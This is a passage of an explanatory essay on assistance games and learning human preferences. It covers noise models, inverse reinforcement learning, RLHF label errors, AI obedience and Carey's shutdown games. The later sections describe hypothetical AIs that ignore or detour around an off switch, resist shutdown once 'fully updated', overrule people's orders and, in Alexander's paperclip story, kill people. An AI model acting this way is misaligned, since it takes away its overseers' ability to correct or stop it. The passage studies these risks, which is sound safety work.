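Underestimating the noise also makes Rob stop asking too early. Suppose Rob stops once it is at least 99% sure. If it assumes each answer changes the odds by a factor of 4, it stops at a lead of four answers. With the correct factor of 1.5, it would need a lead of twelve. When 60% of the answers are right, Rob reaches a lead of four after about 13 questions on average and settles on the wrong preference about one time in six, although it estimates that risk at less than half a percent. Waiting for a lead of twelve would take about 59 questions on average and reduce the errors to less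 than one in a hundred. If only 40% of the answers are right, waiting for the larger lead raises the error rate from 84% to more than 99%.

In an off-switch game with equal stakes, Rob would have stopped deferring to Alice even earlier. A lead of two answers makes it 94% sure, and it believes she is right only 80% of the time. Assuming too much noise is the safer mistake, since it costs extra questions but never turns evidence around. (An AI that simply picked the likelier preference would pick the same one for any assumed share above 50%.)

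Rob could notice that Alice's accuracy is probably not 80%, because at that rate a split as even as 30 to 20 would turn up only about once in a thousand sets of fifty answers. Rob's designers could therefore let it estimate her accuracy along with her preference. But Rob could not tell whether she prefers quiet hotels and is right 60% of the time, or prefers central hotels and is right 40% of the time. Both explanations give every possible series of answers the same probability, so further answers would not help. To choose between them, Rob has to make an assumption, such as that people are right more often than wrong.

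### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wishes from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person as an objective and a *planner*, which is the process, with all its biases, that turns the objective into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. They assume the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the result doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

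Even then, every objective fits the behaviour if it is paired with a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the objective is. Nothing Alice does can rule out that she wants noisy rooms and is very bad at getting them. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that the AI cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some possible objective makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss that any course of action could cause.

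The natural reply is that noisy-room Alice is a far-fetched theory, and that an AI should prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Unfortunately, several absurd pairs are very short:

- The person wants nothing at all, and her planner always produces the behaviour she shows.
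- She gets one point for doing whatever she in fact does, and her planner picks the action with the most points.
- She loses one point for doing whatever she in fact does, and her planner picks the worst action.

Each of these pairs takes hardly more code than a description of Alice's behaviour. No pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than that description, because running the pair's planner on its objective has to reproduce the behaviour. So an AI that looks for the simplest explanation may conclude that Alice is indifferent to everything, or that she has never made a mistake.

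Every sensible explanation of what a person does also has a reversed version. If one theory is that Alice wants a good night's sleep and pursues it fairly well, the reversed theory is that she wants a bad night's sleep and tends to do the opposite of what would get her one. Turning one theory into the other takes two minus signs, so the two programs have nearly the same length. Choosing the shorter program therefore cannot distinguish a person's objective from its exact opposite.

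Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The results hold for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which is a mild condition. The claim that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that such an explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such differences. The reversal does not depend on the conjecture, and it is the more worrying result, since an AI that concluded Alice wanted nothing would at least have no reason to harm her.

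They illustrate the reversal with a poker player who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent and decides to call. She may want to win the money and trust her cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. These objectives are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same move. Anyone who could see how she made the decision would know which objective she had, because they would see whether she judged her chances from her cards or from his confidence. But an AI that inspected a real brain would first have to work out which parts of it represent cards.

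People regularly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a minimal set of them into the AI. One such assumption, that Alice is right more often than not, is enough to break Rob's tie. Evans and colleagues made a richer assumption, that people might plan only a few steps ahead or give too much weight to the present, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. Another approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of somebody who errs systematically.

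The theorem shows that the success of such methods depends on an assumption that designers have to get right themselves, because no amount of behaviour can confirm it. It does not show that the methods fail.

### How wrong a model of people can be

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong objective. Research on this question mostly concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an objective from a person's behaviour over many steps. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an AI with unlimited data that assumes one model of behaviour while people follow another. The looser of their two standards requires the learned objective to have the same best courses of action as the true one. The stricter standard requires it to rank all courses of action in the same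 order, which matters if the best one turns out to be impossible and the AI must choose among the rest.

An AI that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error under either standard. Under the looser standard, an AI that assumes noisy rationality learns correctly from anyone who takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. Alice meets this condition at 60% but not at 40%. Under the stricter standard, the only error this AI can tolerate is a wrong value of β, because the exact proportions of her choices matter, not just their order by frequency.

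All the standard models also fail if they use the wrong *discount rate*, the rate at which a person's concern for a reward shrinks as it moves into the future, or a wrong account of what her actions lead to. An error in the discount rate is almost unavoidable, since economists' estimates of human discount rates vary widely. If Alice chooses a plain breakfast today over a better dinner tomorrow, she may love breakfast or she may be impatient, and an AI with the wrong figure for her impatience will mistake some of that impatience for a love of breakfast.

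*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct objective, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would lead to one. The paper measures how far apart two objectives are on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing all differences that never affect how an objective ranks courses of action. Two objectives give the same ranking at 0 and opposite rankings at 1, and unrelated objectives are about 0.7 apart. If the assumed discount rate or the assumed effects of actions are wrong by any amount, the learned objective can be at least 0.5 away from the true one.

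To see why, suppose an objective includes something like a loan, with a bonus of 950 for entering some situation and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. For someone who values the next step's rewards at 95% of today's, the two cancel out. The loan doesn't change her behaviour, so an AI that watches her cannot tell whether it is part of her objective. Someone who values the next step's rewards at 96% of today's counts the penalty as 960 and loses 10 every time. If the loan were a thousand times as large, she would lose 10,000, and avoiding such situations would outweigh everything else she cares about. Objectives that produce the same behaviour at one discount rate can therefore produce very different behaviour at a slightly different rate.

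This is a worst case, and few people have huge hidden loans in their objectives. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid the problem by limiting the objectives the AI considers, but the designers would then have to make sure the true objective was still included.

The 2024 paper has another negative result, about small errors in the observed behaviour. If a model has behaviour change smoothly with the objective, as noisy rationality does, it cannot guarantee that such an error leads to only a small error in the learned objective. For example, if quiet hotels are better for Alice by only a hundredth of β, she will choose them 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if her preference were reversed. An error of half a percentage point would therefore make her preference look like its opposite, and telling a 50.25% preference from a coin flip would take well over 100,000 choices.

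This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure doesn't include how much a person cares. If Alice is that close to indifferent, Rob does her little harm by getting her preference backwards. But the same mistake could seriously harm someone who cares a great deal and answers almost at random because she cannot judge the options.

### When a better model of people is worth having

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also find that an adversary could choose small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred objective. But they identify conditions under which the error in the objective is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound on the error in the objective, so research that improves models of human behaviour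 would directly tighten that bound. They tested the theory on simulated control tasks, using both artificial and human data.

Skalse and Abate object that the proportional bound assumes exactly one objective fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They also object that many of the results need strong log-concavity. This roughly means that the fit has a single peak and gets steadily and steeply worse on all sides of it, so a small error in the model can move the peak only a little. Nobody has shown that real data usually have this property. Their third objection is to measuring error by the plain numerical distance between two objectives. Doubling every number in an objective changes no decision but can create a large distance. Two objectives with tiny numbers can also be close together and recommend opposite actions.

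The two groups agree that the worst case is bad but disagree about how much we can conclude from it. The hopeful result applies when people's choices clearly identify one objective, while the discount-rate result relies on families of objectives that all fit those choices. A designer can narrow such a family by asking about situations in which the remaining objectives would lead to different choices, but not by watching more of the same behaviour.

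Experiments suggest that modelling people well is worth the effort. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and measured how well a robot could infer what they wanted in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Irrationality sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier when the robot knew which kind it was dealing with. The robot did much worse when it wrongly assumed noisy rationality, and this loss greatly outweighed the differences between kinds of irrationality.

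In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid of squares considers only rewards within four steps. She heads for a reward near the bottom because she cannot see the one at the top. A robot that thinks she is noisily rational assumes that she has compared the two, and infers that the top reward cannot be much better. If the robot knows she is short-sighted, it learns only that she likes the bottom reward and stays uncertain about the rest.

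A person's mistakes can show how strongly she prefers one option to another. If a perfectly rational traveller always books the quiet hotel, her choices show that she prefers it, but not by how much. If a noisily rational traveller books it 73% of the time, the difference between the hotels is worth one β to her. At 99%, it would be worth 4.6 β. But Rob can use this information only if it knows how her mistakes depend on what is at stake.

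### Testing models of people in Minecraft

The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues allows a direct comparison of such models, because it learned entirely from simulated players before it met real ones. The researchers built eight models of a human player. Two of them chose actions to maximize reward, one of these being an approximation of noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of 18 building sessions by five people. The other three combined imitation with planning, so that they looked for useful moves but favoured those a person would make. The best model of each of these kinds compares with real players as follows, with the noisily rational model standing for the reward-maximizing pair:

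| Model of the player | Error in predicting real players' moves | House complete after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.2 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The noisily rational player built much too fast and predicted real moves very badly. The imitator predicted them well, but its small errors accumulated and left many houses unfinished. The combined model came close to real players in both respects. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with the other seven. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing players did worst, which agrees with what Chan and colleagues found in a much simpler setting.

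Another advantage of the imitation models over a single value of β is that they take the player's past moves into account, so one model can cover people with different levels of skill and adjust to a particular player as that player makes more moves.

The assistant combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The network suggests the assistant's next move and predicts both what the player will do next and which type of block belongs at each location in the finished house. That last prediction is the assistant's belief about the objective. After each game, training adjusted the network's predictions to match the true plan. The network therefore learned from experience how reliably a placed block indicates the plan, and nobody had to set an error rate by hand. But it learned this from a simulated player. If real people make mistakes that the simulated player never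 made, the assistant will treat those mistakes as what they want.

This explicit belief seems to have helped. The researchers also tried PPO, a standard method that has to learn from rewards alone both what the player wants and how to help. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. After careful tuning it contributed about 7% of the house. The assistant with the separate belief contributed 27% and reduced the simulated player's work from 200 actions to 158. The tuning included rewarding PPO only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because it gives an assistant a reason to keep the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

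Sixteen people took part in the study with human players. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They did not know which helper they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. With sixteen people, the margins of error are about half a point or a little less, so the ranking is fairly clear, but the exact gaps are uncertain.

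The study provides little evidence about bias. The participants could see the house they were supposed to build, so nobody was wrong about the goal. Their errors were slips and detours, which resemble noise. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the ones it trained on, so it had not learned to expect a player who wanted something very different.

Recent theory makes even stronger assumptions about people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the human and the assistant together achieve on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer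 science is false. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but she has to follow a prescribed algorithm that recalculates a joint plan from all her past preferences, and the assistant has to see the exact reward after every round. If she departs from the algorithm, through carelessness or for any other reason, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Wrong and inconsistent labels in language-model training

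Developers of language models collect human answers on a much larger scale. In RLHF, they train a *reward model* to predict which replies raters will pick by giving each reply a score. They usually assume that raters are noisily rational, so the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B follows the same formula as in the off-switch game, with A's score minus B's in place of U.

Random errors in the labels predictably shrink the differences between these scores. Suppose that attentive raters would pick A 90% of the time, but one label in five is reversed at random. The recorded share of picks for A drops to 74%, and the reward model learns a difference of about 1.0 β between the two replies instead of 2.2 β. If attentive raters would pick A 99% of the time, the recorded share is 79%, and the difference falls from 4.6 β to about 1.3 β.

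The better reply still gets the higher score at any random error rate below 50%, but strong preferences shrink more than moderate ones. The second difference was about twice as large as the first before the errors, and is only about 1.3 times as large afterwards. This matters when an assistant has to trade one quality against another. If raters dislike a dangerous medical error far more than a clumsy sentence, random label errors make the two look closer in severity than raters consider them, and collecting more labels of the same quality does not correct this. A developer who knew the error rate could put it into the formula and recover the original differences.

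Collecting more labels does not correct a bias in them. If raters pick the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time because it looks more thorough, the reward model learns to add about 0.4 β for length, and further labels only make its estimate of this bonus more precise. Training then pushes the assistant toward replies that score highly, so a slight bias in the raters' choices can lengthen nearly every reply. Replies that actively mislead raters can earn a bonus in the same way.

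Labels can also be inconsistent even when nobody makes a mistake. If raters split 60 to 40 between a blunt reply and a gentle one, they may all slightly prefer bluntness, or they may belong to two groups with firm and opposite tastes. A single score records both cases as a slight preference. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know who gave which label or ask the same people again. This is a milder form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since extra information about the raters can resolve the ambiguity.

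### Which systems are uncertain about the objective

When a reward model predicts that raters will split 60 to 40 between two replies, the 60 percent is the probability that the next rater will choose the first reply, not the probability that the first reply is better. After a million labels, the prediction could still be 60 to 40, and there could be very little uncertainty about that split. Ordinary RLHF reduces everything the raters revealed to one score per reply and treats that score as the objective. The arguments for an AI deferring to people depend on uncertainty about which reply is better, which shrinks as evidence comes in.

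The first stage of training for the imitating Minecraft assistants similarly produced a model with no separate belief about the house the player wants. The model acts when it is confident about her next move and otherwise waits, so its apparent caution concerns only what she will do. In the games Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied, the assistant learns which response to each human action earns the most reward, and it does not need a belief about the human's preferences either.

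Of these systems, only the assistant trained with AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues' method, has an explicit probability distribution over objectives that changes as it watches a person. This distribution is simplified in that it gives separate probabilities for each location, so it can be unsure about every block of a roof without representing that the blocks belong to one of two possible roofs.

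Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how a language model could acquire something similar. A second language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and a third model that knew the task would judge the result. This training would give the assistant a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. The assistant would also learn what errors to expect from people by talking to a language model's imitation of them, so how it interpreted real users' answers would depend on how accurate that imitation was.

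## When the AI overrules people, and when its designers were wrong

An AI that learns from someone's answers will eventually receive an order that conflicts with what it has learned. If Alice has asked Rob for quiet hotels for years and then orders a room above a nightclub, Rob can book it, or decide that she tapped the wrong option and overrule her. Overruling her helps if Rob is right about what she wants, but does harm if Rob's designers gave it wrong assumptions about what she might want. In that case, she may also be unable to correct Rob through her orders.

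### Orders as evidence

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this situation as a supervision game. In every round the human orders the AI to take one of several options, and the AI then does whatever it judges best. As in other assistance games, the human and the AI share a reward that only the human knows, so the AI treats her orders as evidence about that reward. The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen option's *features*. For a hotel, these might be its price, its distance from the centre and how quiet it is. The weights are the objective, and they describe how much Alice cares about each feature.

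Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, this one never gives up its choice. It learns from the human without deferring to her.

Milli and colleagues measure an AI's *obedience*, which is the probability that it follows an order. They also measure its *autonomy advantage*, which is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with an AI that follows every order. An AI that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so an AI has to disobey sometimes to earn more.

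Suppose Alice prefers quiet hotels to central ones and orders the right kind 80% of the time. A blindly obedient Rob gets 80% of the bookings right. A Rob that learns from her orders will eventually be almost sure that she prefers quiet hotels and will book one every time, following the 80% of her orders that are right and overruling the rest. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI's estimate of the objective converges to the truth, its obedience converges to the share of orders that are optimal, and its autonomy advantage becomes as large as it can be.

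The worse the human's orders are, the more the AI can eventually gain by overruling them. If Alice were right only 60% of the time, Rob could eventually correct 40% of the bookings. But it would need more trips to find out what she wants, because it would learn less from each order. The paper's simulations show both effects.

### Why the best AI obeys only a rational human

The best possible AI in this game averages the objectives it considers possible, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and takes the option that scores highest on the average. Milli and colleagues prove that this AI obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she never makes a mistake, each order rules out all objectives under which another option would have been better, so the option she ordered is best under every objective that remains. If she does make mistakes, the AI will eventually learn enough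 to recognize some of them, and it will disobey those orders because obeying them would lose reward.

Both halves of the proof require the AI to have a correct model. The first half assumes the AI knows that Alice never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that the AI, Rob, starts out 90% sure that Alice prefers central hotels and assumes that 80% of her orders are right. Her first order for a quiet hotel reduces the odds in favour of central ones from 9:1 to 9:4. Rob still thinks she probably prefers a central hotel, so he overrules her, even if she has never made a mistake. The second half requires a prior that gives the true objective some probability, since otherwise the AI cannot converge on it.

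The theorem that the best AI never does worse than an obedient one holds only on average, and the AI calculates that average from its own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the AI can expect to gain by disobeying but actually lose every time it does.

### A learner that gives early orders the benefit of the doubt

Averaging over every possible objective takes too much computation in complicated settings. A method that needs less is *maximum likelihood*, in which the AI ignores its prior and adopts the single objective that makes the past orders most probable. (After one order, larger weights always make that order more probable, so designers have to cap the weights.) A maximum-likelihood learner will follow the human's first order whenever at least one AI that acts on an estimate of the objective would, because it has no prior that could outweigh the order. In the example above, it would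 have booked the quiet hotel.

Such a learner also acts the same whatever value of β its designers assume. The choices of a noisily rational person depend only on her weights divided by β. If the designers set β twice as high as it should be, the AI estimates weights that are twice as large, and its ranking of the options stays the same. This result holds only if people are noisily rational, so it gives no protection against bias. It also doesn't apply to the averaging AI, because β determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh that AI's prior.

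A maximum-likelihood learner obeys early orders in the supervision game, but an AI that kept only its best estimate never deferred in Benavoli and colleagues' simulations of the off-switch game. The results differ because of when the AI hears from the person. In the supervision game, it has already received the order when it acts. It obeys early orders because they change its estimate so that it agrees with them, and it has no reason to obey once it disagrees. In the off-switch game, it would have to wait for an answer, and an AI with a single estimate expects to gain nothing by waiting.

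### Missing and extra features

In their simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the human and the AI 10 options per round, each with 10 features. They drew the features and the weights at random and set β to 2. With the correct list of features, the maximum-likelihood AI earned more than a blindly obedient one, and it became less obedient as it learned.

The researchers then gave the AI a wrong list of features. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it did with the correct list and still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. When they left features out, it obeyed less often than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning people would have been better off with an AI that did exactly as it was told.

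An extra feature gives the AI another way to explain a surprising order. If Rob tracks lobby colours, it may suspect for a while that Alice ordered a hotel for its green walls. Without that feature, Rob would have treated the order as a mistake. As more orders come in, the weight Rob gives to lobby colour shrinks towards zero, so the extra feature only delays Rob's learning.

Leaving out a feature that matters to the person does lasting damage. Suppose Alice always wants the quieter of two hotels and orders it 90% of the time, but Rob's designers left out quiet, so Rob compares hotels only by price. The quieter hotel is also the cheaper one on 60% of her trips, so she orders the cheaper hotel on 58% of them (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Over fifty trips, Rob sees about 29 orders for the cheaper hotel and 21 for the more expensive one. If Rob assumes that 80% of her orders are right, it calculates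 from this lead of eight that the odds are about 65,000 to one that she prefers cheap hotels. Rob then books the cheaper hotel every time, and she gets the quieter one on 60% of her trips, compared with 90% if Rob had simply obeyed.

Alice's wish for quiet looks to Rob like random error. If Rob could revise its estimate of her accuracy, it would conclude that she likes low prices and is very careless. The designers' mistake looks like Alice's in the data, and it makes Rob less willing to defer to her.

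Milli and colleagues recommend giving an AI too many features rather than too few. This is sensible, but nobody can list everything people might care about, and each extra feature slows the AI's learning.

### A trial period of obedience

Some orders make no sense under any objective the AI can represent. Suppose three hotels stand along a road, one, two and three kilometres from the centre, and Rob assumes that guests care only about distance. A guest who likes to be central would want the first hotel and one who likes to be far out would want the third, so no guest in Rob's model would want the middle one. If Alice orders the middle hotel because she likes its garden, Rob will refuse, even if this is her first order.

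Milli and colleagues use such refusals to detect missing features. During a trial period (ten rounds in their simulation), the AI obeys every order and works out what it would have done if it had heard only that order. A maximum-likelihood learner should agree with nearly all of these orders, because it follows any first order that some objective could justify. If the AI disagrees with more than a small share of them, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement after the trial. In the simulation, an AI with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

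The test would not have helped Alice in the example with two hotels. An order for the cheaper hotel fits a guest who likes low prices, and an order for the more expensive one fits a guest who likes high prices, so Rob would find every order reasonable by itself and pass the test.

With ten options, the test can detect an AI that models only a few of the ten features, but not one that models nine. If the nine features take random values, each of the ten options is the best under some set of weights, so the AI can explain any order it receives. Omitting one of ten equally important features may do little harm, but the AI would also pass the test if the missing feature mattered more to people than the other nine together.

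*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes an error that this kind of test cannot find. A human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the AI's world model treats the two as the same, so the AI believes it predicts her choices perfectly. When the trial ends and the AI acts for itself, it happens to take the bad action every time. Carey adds that if the good action was shutting down, the AI would now ignore every instruction to shut down.

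### A sign error in the reward

Carey's main example is a game in which the programmers may have made a mistake in the reward. The AI can carry out a safe plan, which is worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, whose value depends on a preference θ that only she knows. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The programmers mean to write the value of the risky plan as 2 − 52θ, so it is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. With a probability of 10%, they get the sign wrong and write 2 + 52θ. The AI does not know that this mistake is possible.

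The faulty AI thinks the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it chooses the risky plan whatever the human orders. It is still uncertain about θ, as the designers of assistance games intend, but this uncertainty is useless because no value of θ would change its decision.

| Case | Probability | Best possible result for the human | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
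| Correct reward, θ = 0 | 45% | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct reward, θ = 1 | 45% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Sign error, θ = 0 | 5% | 2 | 0.10 |
| Sign error, θ = 1 | 5% | −50 | −2.50 |

The last case alone contributes −2.5. The human can never earn more than 2 in the other cases, so Carey concludes that the human loses the game whatever she does. The four rows add up to −1.05 at best, compared with 1.5 if the programmers never made the error. Carey picked payoffs that make the total negative, and with the same payoffs it would be positive if the probability of the error were below about 6%. But no order the human gave would reduce the damage in the last case, however rare that case was.

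Carey then adds a shutdown button halfway through the risky plan. If the human orders a shutdown there and the AI obeys, the result is 0. The faulty AI expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order, and the button does not improve the total.

The programmers could instead hard-code the AI to shut down whenever the human tells it to, whatever it expects to gain by continuing. She can then order the safe plan, and order a shutdown if the AI starts the risky one anyway. A working AI follows the first order and gets 1, while a faulty one is shut down and gets 0, so the expected result is 0.9. If she also orders the risky plan whenever she really wants it, the expected result rises to 1.45. The faulty AI is still wrong about the reward, but the shutdown no longer depends on what it believes.

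### An AI that avoids its off switch

A hard-coded shutdown controls only what the AI does once it has reached the button. In Carey's next game, the AI can take a detour to the end of the risky plan without passing the button. The AI assumes that the human gives a random order with a probability below 1%, so it sees a tiny chance that she will shut it down by accident. The detour has no penalty, so even this tiny chance is enough reason to take it. The faulty AI goes around the button, nobody can stop it, and the best possible average is again −1.05.

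A working AI would take the same detour when θ is 0, because it would lose 2 if a person shut it down by accident. People therefore could not identify a faulty AI by watching which ones avoid the button. An AI also gains more by avoiding the button when the person seems more careless.

Designers could try rewarding the AI for shutting down. Carey considers a reward of 100, which the human does not value. The faulty AI prefers 100 to anything it could get from the risky plan, so it goes to the button and shuts down. But the working AI also prefers 100 to the 1 or 2 it could earn by being useful, so it shuts down too, and the game is worth nothing to the human. A different amount would not help. The faulty AI expects 28 on average from the risky plan, so the reward would have to be about that large to attract it, and anything above 2 would make the working AI shut down.

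In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed a more careful scheme, *utility indifference*, which gives the AI a reward equal to what it would have expected if it had not shut down. The AI should then have no reason to seek or avoid the button. Carey tests a simple version, in which this reward equals what the AI expects once it has reached the button. If the detour reduces the AI's reward by 0.01, the AI goes to the button, and the human can get 0.9 as before. If the detour increases its reward by 0.01, perhaps because the AI can reuse parts of the switch, it avoids the button and the game is a loss again.

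Keeping the AI exactly indifferent does not solve the problem, because the theory then doesn't determine what it will do. If it asked the human whenever two options were equally good, it would have to ask her about everything, because shutting down would always be as good as its best alternative.

Carey explains that the earlier theorems do not protect people here because Milli and colleagues, like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues before them, assume that the AI forms its beliefs about θ by reasoning correctly from a correct starting point. *The Veto Variable* applies the same warning to an AI with a wrong prior about how rational people are. People want an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong, so it should work even if the prior, the reward or the AI's categories of action contain errors.

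Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The detour shows that the AI also needs a reason to leave the module alone, which later designs try to supply. For example, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assigns separate utilities to deferring to people and to preserving their access to the off switch, and ranks both strictly above the task reward.

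### An AI that has learned all it can

Carey's AI is faulty because of a programming mistake. Another argument applies to an AI that follows its instructions correctly and is unsure of its objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Scott Alexander (2022) explains it in plain terms in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley.

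Alexander imagines an AI whose designers only half succeeded. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. People rush to switch it off. They point out that if it lets them, they will fill the universe with good things, many in the right colour, whereas the AI might get the colour wrong. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

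The argument has six steps:

1. An AI that learns its objective has a rule for turning evidence into an objective. It aims at whatever the rule would produce after all the evidence is in, and this may differ from what people want.
2. It accepts shutdown only if it expects a better result, by that standard, from letting people decide than from deciding itself.
3. People's decision can be better by that standard only if they know something about the objective that the AI does not.
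4. The AI can obtain this knowledge by asking and watching, without letting anyone switch it off.
5. Once it expects to learn nothing more that is worth the cost, it acts on the average of the objectives that remain possible. From then on, it behaves like an AI with a fixed objective.
6. A capable AI can foresee this stage, so it already has a reason to prevent a shutdown now.

An AI may stop deferring to people if it can stay on and learn its objective. Suppose it has narrowed the possibilities down to red paperclips and yellow staples, equally likely, and that the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If it guesses now, it expects 0.5. If it shuts down, people will make the right product less efficiently, which might be worth 0.8. With only these two options, it shuts down. But if it can stay on, find out which product is right and then make it, it expects almost 1. With a million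 possibilities, guessing would be far worse than shutting down, but staying on to learn would still be better than both.

Step 4 is false in the one-step off-switch game, where the AI can learn only from the human's decision, but it is hard to deny for most real assistants.

Russell objected that the AI in Alexander's example is absolutely certain of something false, which should never happen to an AI that starts with a broad prior. Yudkowsky replied that the AI does not need to be certain, because it stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth looking for, and it may still be very uncertain then. Rob would have been in this position with Alice's first hotel if it could not have asked her.

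If designers tried to keep the AI permanently unsure by making it believe that people's behaviour cannot settle what they want, the AI would have no reason to obey an order to shut down, because the order would give it no information about what people want.

Russell also questioned whether an AI that stays on just to observe is doing anything wrong. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, people lose nothing. If it might do harm, for example because the AI is blocking a railway line, the AI cannot be sure that people would allow it, so it will ask. This works as long as the AI thinks it has something to learn from their answer. The worry in step 6 is about what the AI will do afterwards, when people may no longer be able to stop it.

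Step 3 may understate what people have to offer. People usually switch a system off to repair and restart it, so the AI should compare itself with a better version of itself rather than with people working alone. But this comparison favours shutdown only if the AI doubts its own rule for learning. If it trusts the rule, it will expect the repair to replace a right objective with a wrong one. The problem may arise long before an AI has learned everything. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) warns that a partly learned goal often gives an AI a reason to avoid further changes to it, which could stop training from instilling the goal its developers intended.

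### If the truth was among the AI's hypotheses

Defenders of assistance games can accept most of this but deny that it matters. If the AI's hypotheses included the true objective and the AI has learned correctly from the evidence, it has stopped deferring because it knows what people want about as well as anyone could. Russell pointed out that the paperclip story depends on a very strange prior, under which people want the universe covered in paperclips of one of three colours and every other wish has zero probability.

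The faulty AI in Carey's game gave the correct reward zero probability, so even a thousand orders would not have made it obey. Suppose it had instead given the correct reward a 1% probability and assumed that one order in a hundred is random. Before hearing from the human, it would put the chance that the risky plan is a disaster at 0.5% and the plan's expected value at 27.5. An order for the safe plan is about 200 times as likely if the risky plan is a disaster as it is if the faulty reward is right. After a single order, the AI would therefore put the chance of disaster at about 50% and the risky plan's expected value at about −11, so it would obey. A prior probability of slightly more than half a percent for the correct reward would have been enough.

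The result also depends on how much human error the AI expects. If it expected half of all orders to be random, an order for the safe plan would be only three times as likely in the disastrous case as otherwise. The AI would need five such orders to change its decision, but in Carey's game it receives only one before it sets off.

An AI that misunderstands people's mistakes can reach the wrong conclusion even if it starts by giving the truth a substantial probability. When Rob asked Alice fifty times about quiet and central hotels, the truth was one of its two hypotheses, and it could still become almost certain of the wrong one. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post writes that an irrational human is mostly harmless if the AI knows exactly how she is irrational and its prior gives enough probability to her true values. Problems with a fully updated AI start when either assumption is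 wrong. A co-author agrees that this is a severe problem, and doubts that anyone could remove all error from a model of people without fully simulating human minds.

Russell argued that the AI can be useful even if its prior excludes the exact truth. If it settles on an objective that gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they are probably still much better off than they would be by their own efforts. That is true, but measuring the mistake by its results assumes that the results are good. A small gap in the list of features can have large effects, and the better an AI is at searching, the more it can sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. When Rob ignored quiet and chose between two hotels, Alice got the noisier one on 40% of her trips. If Rob could search ten thousand hotels for the lowest price, he might well choose one next to the motorway, where the noise keeps the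 price down.

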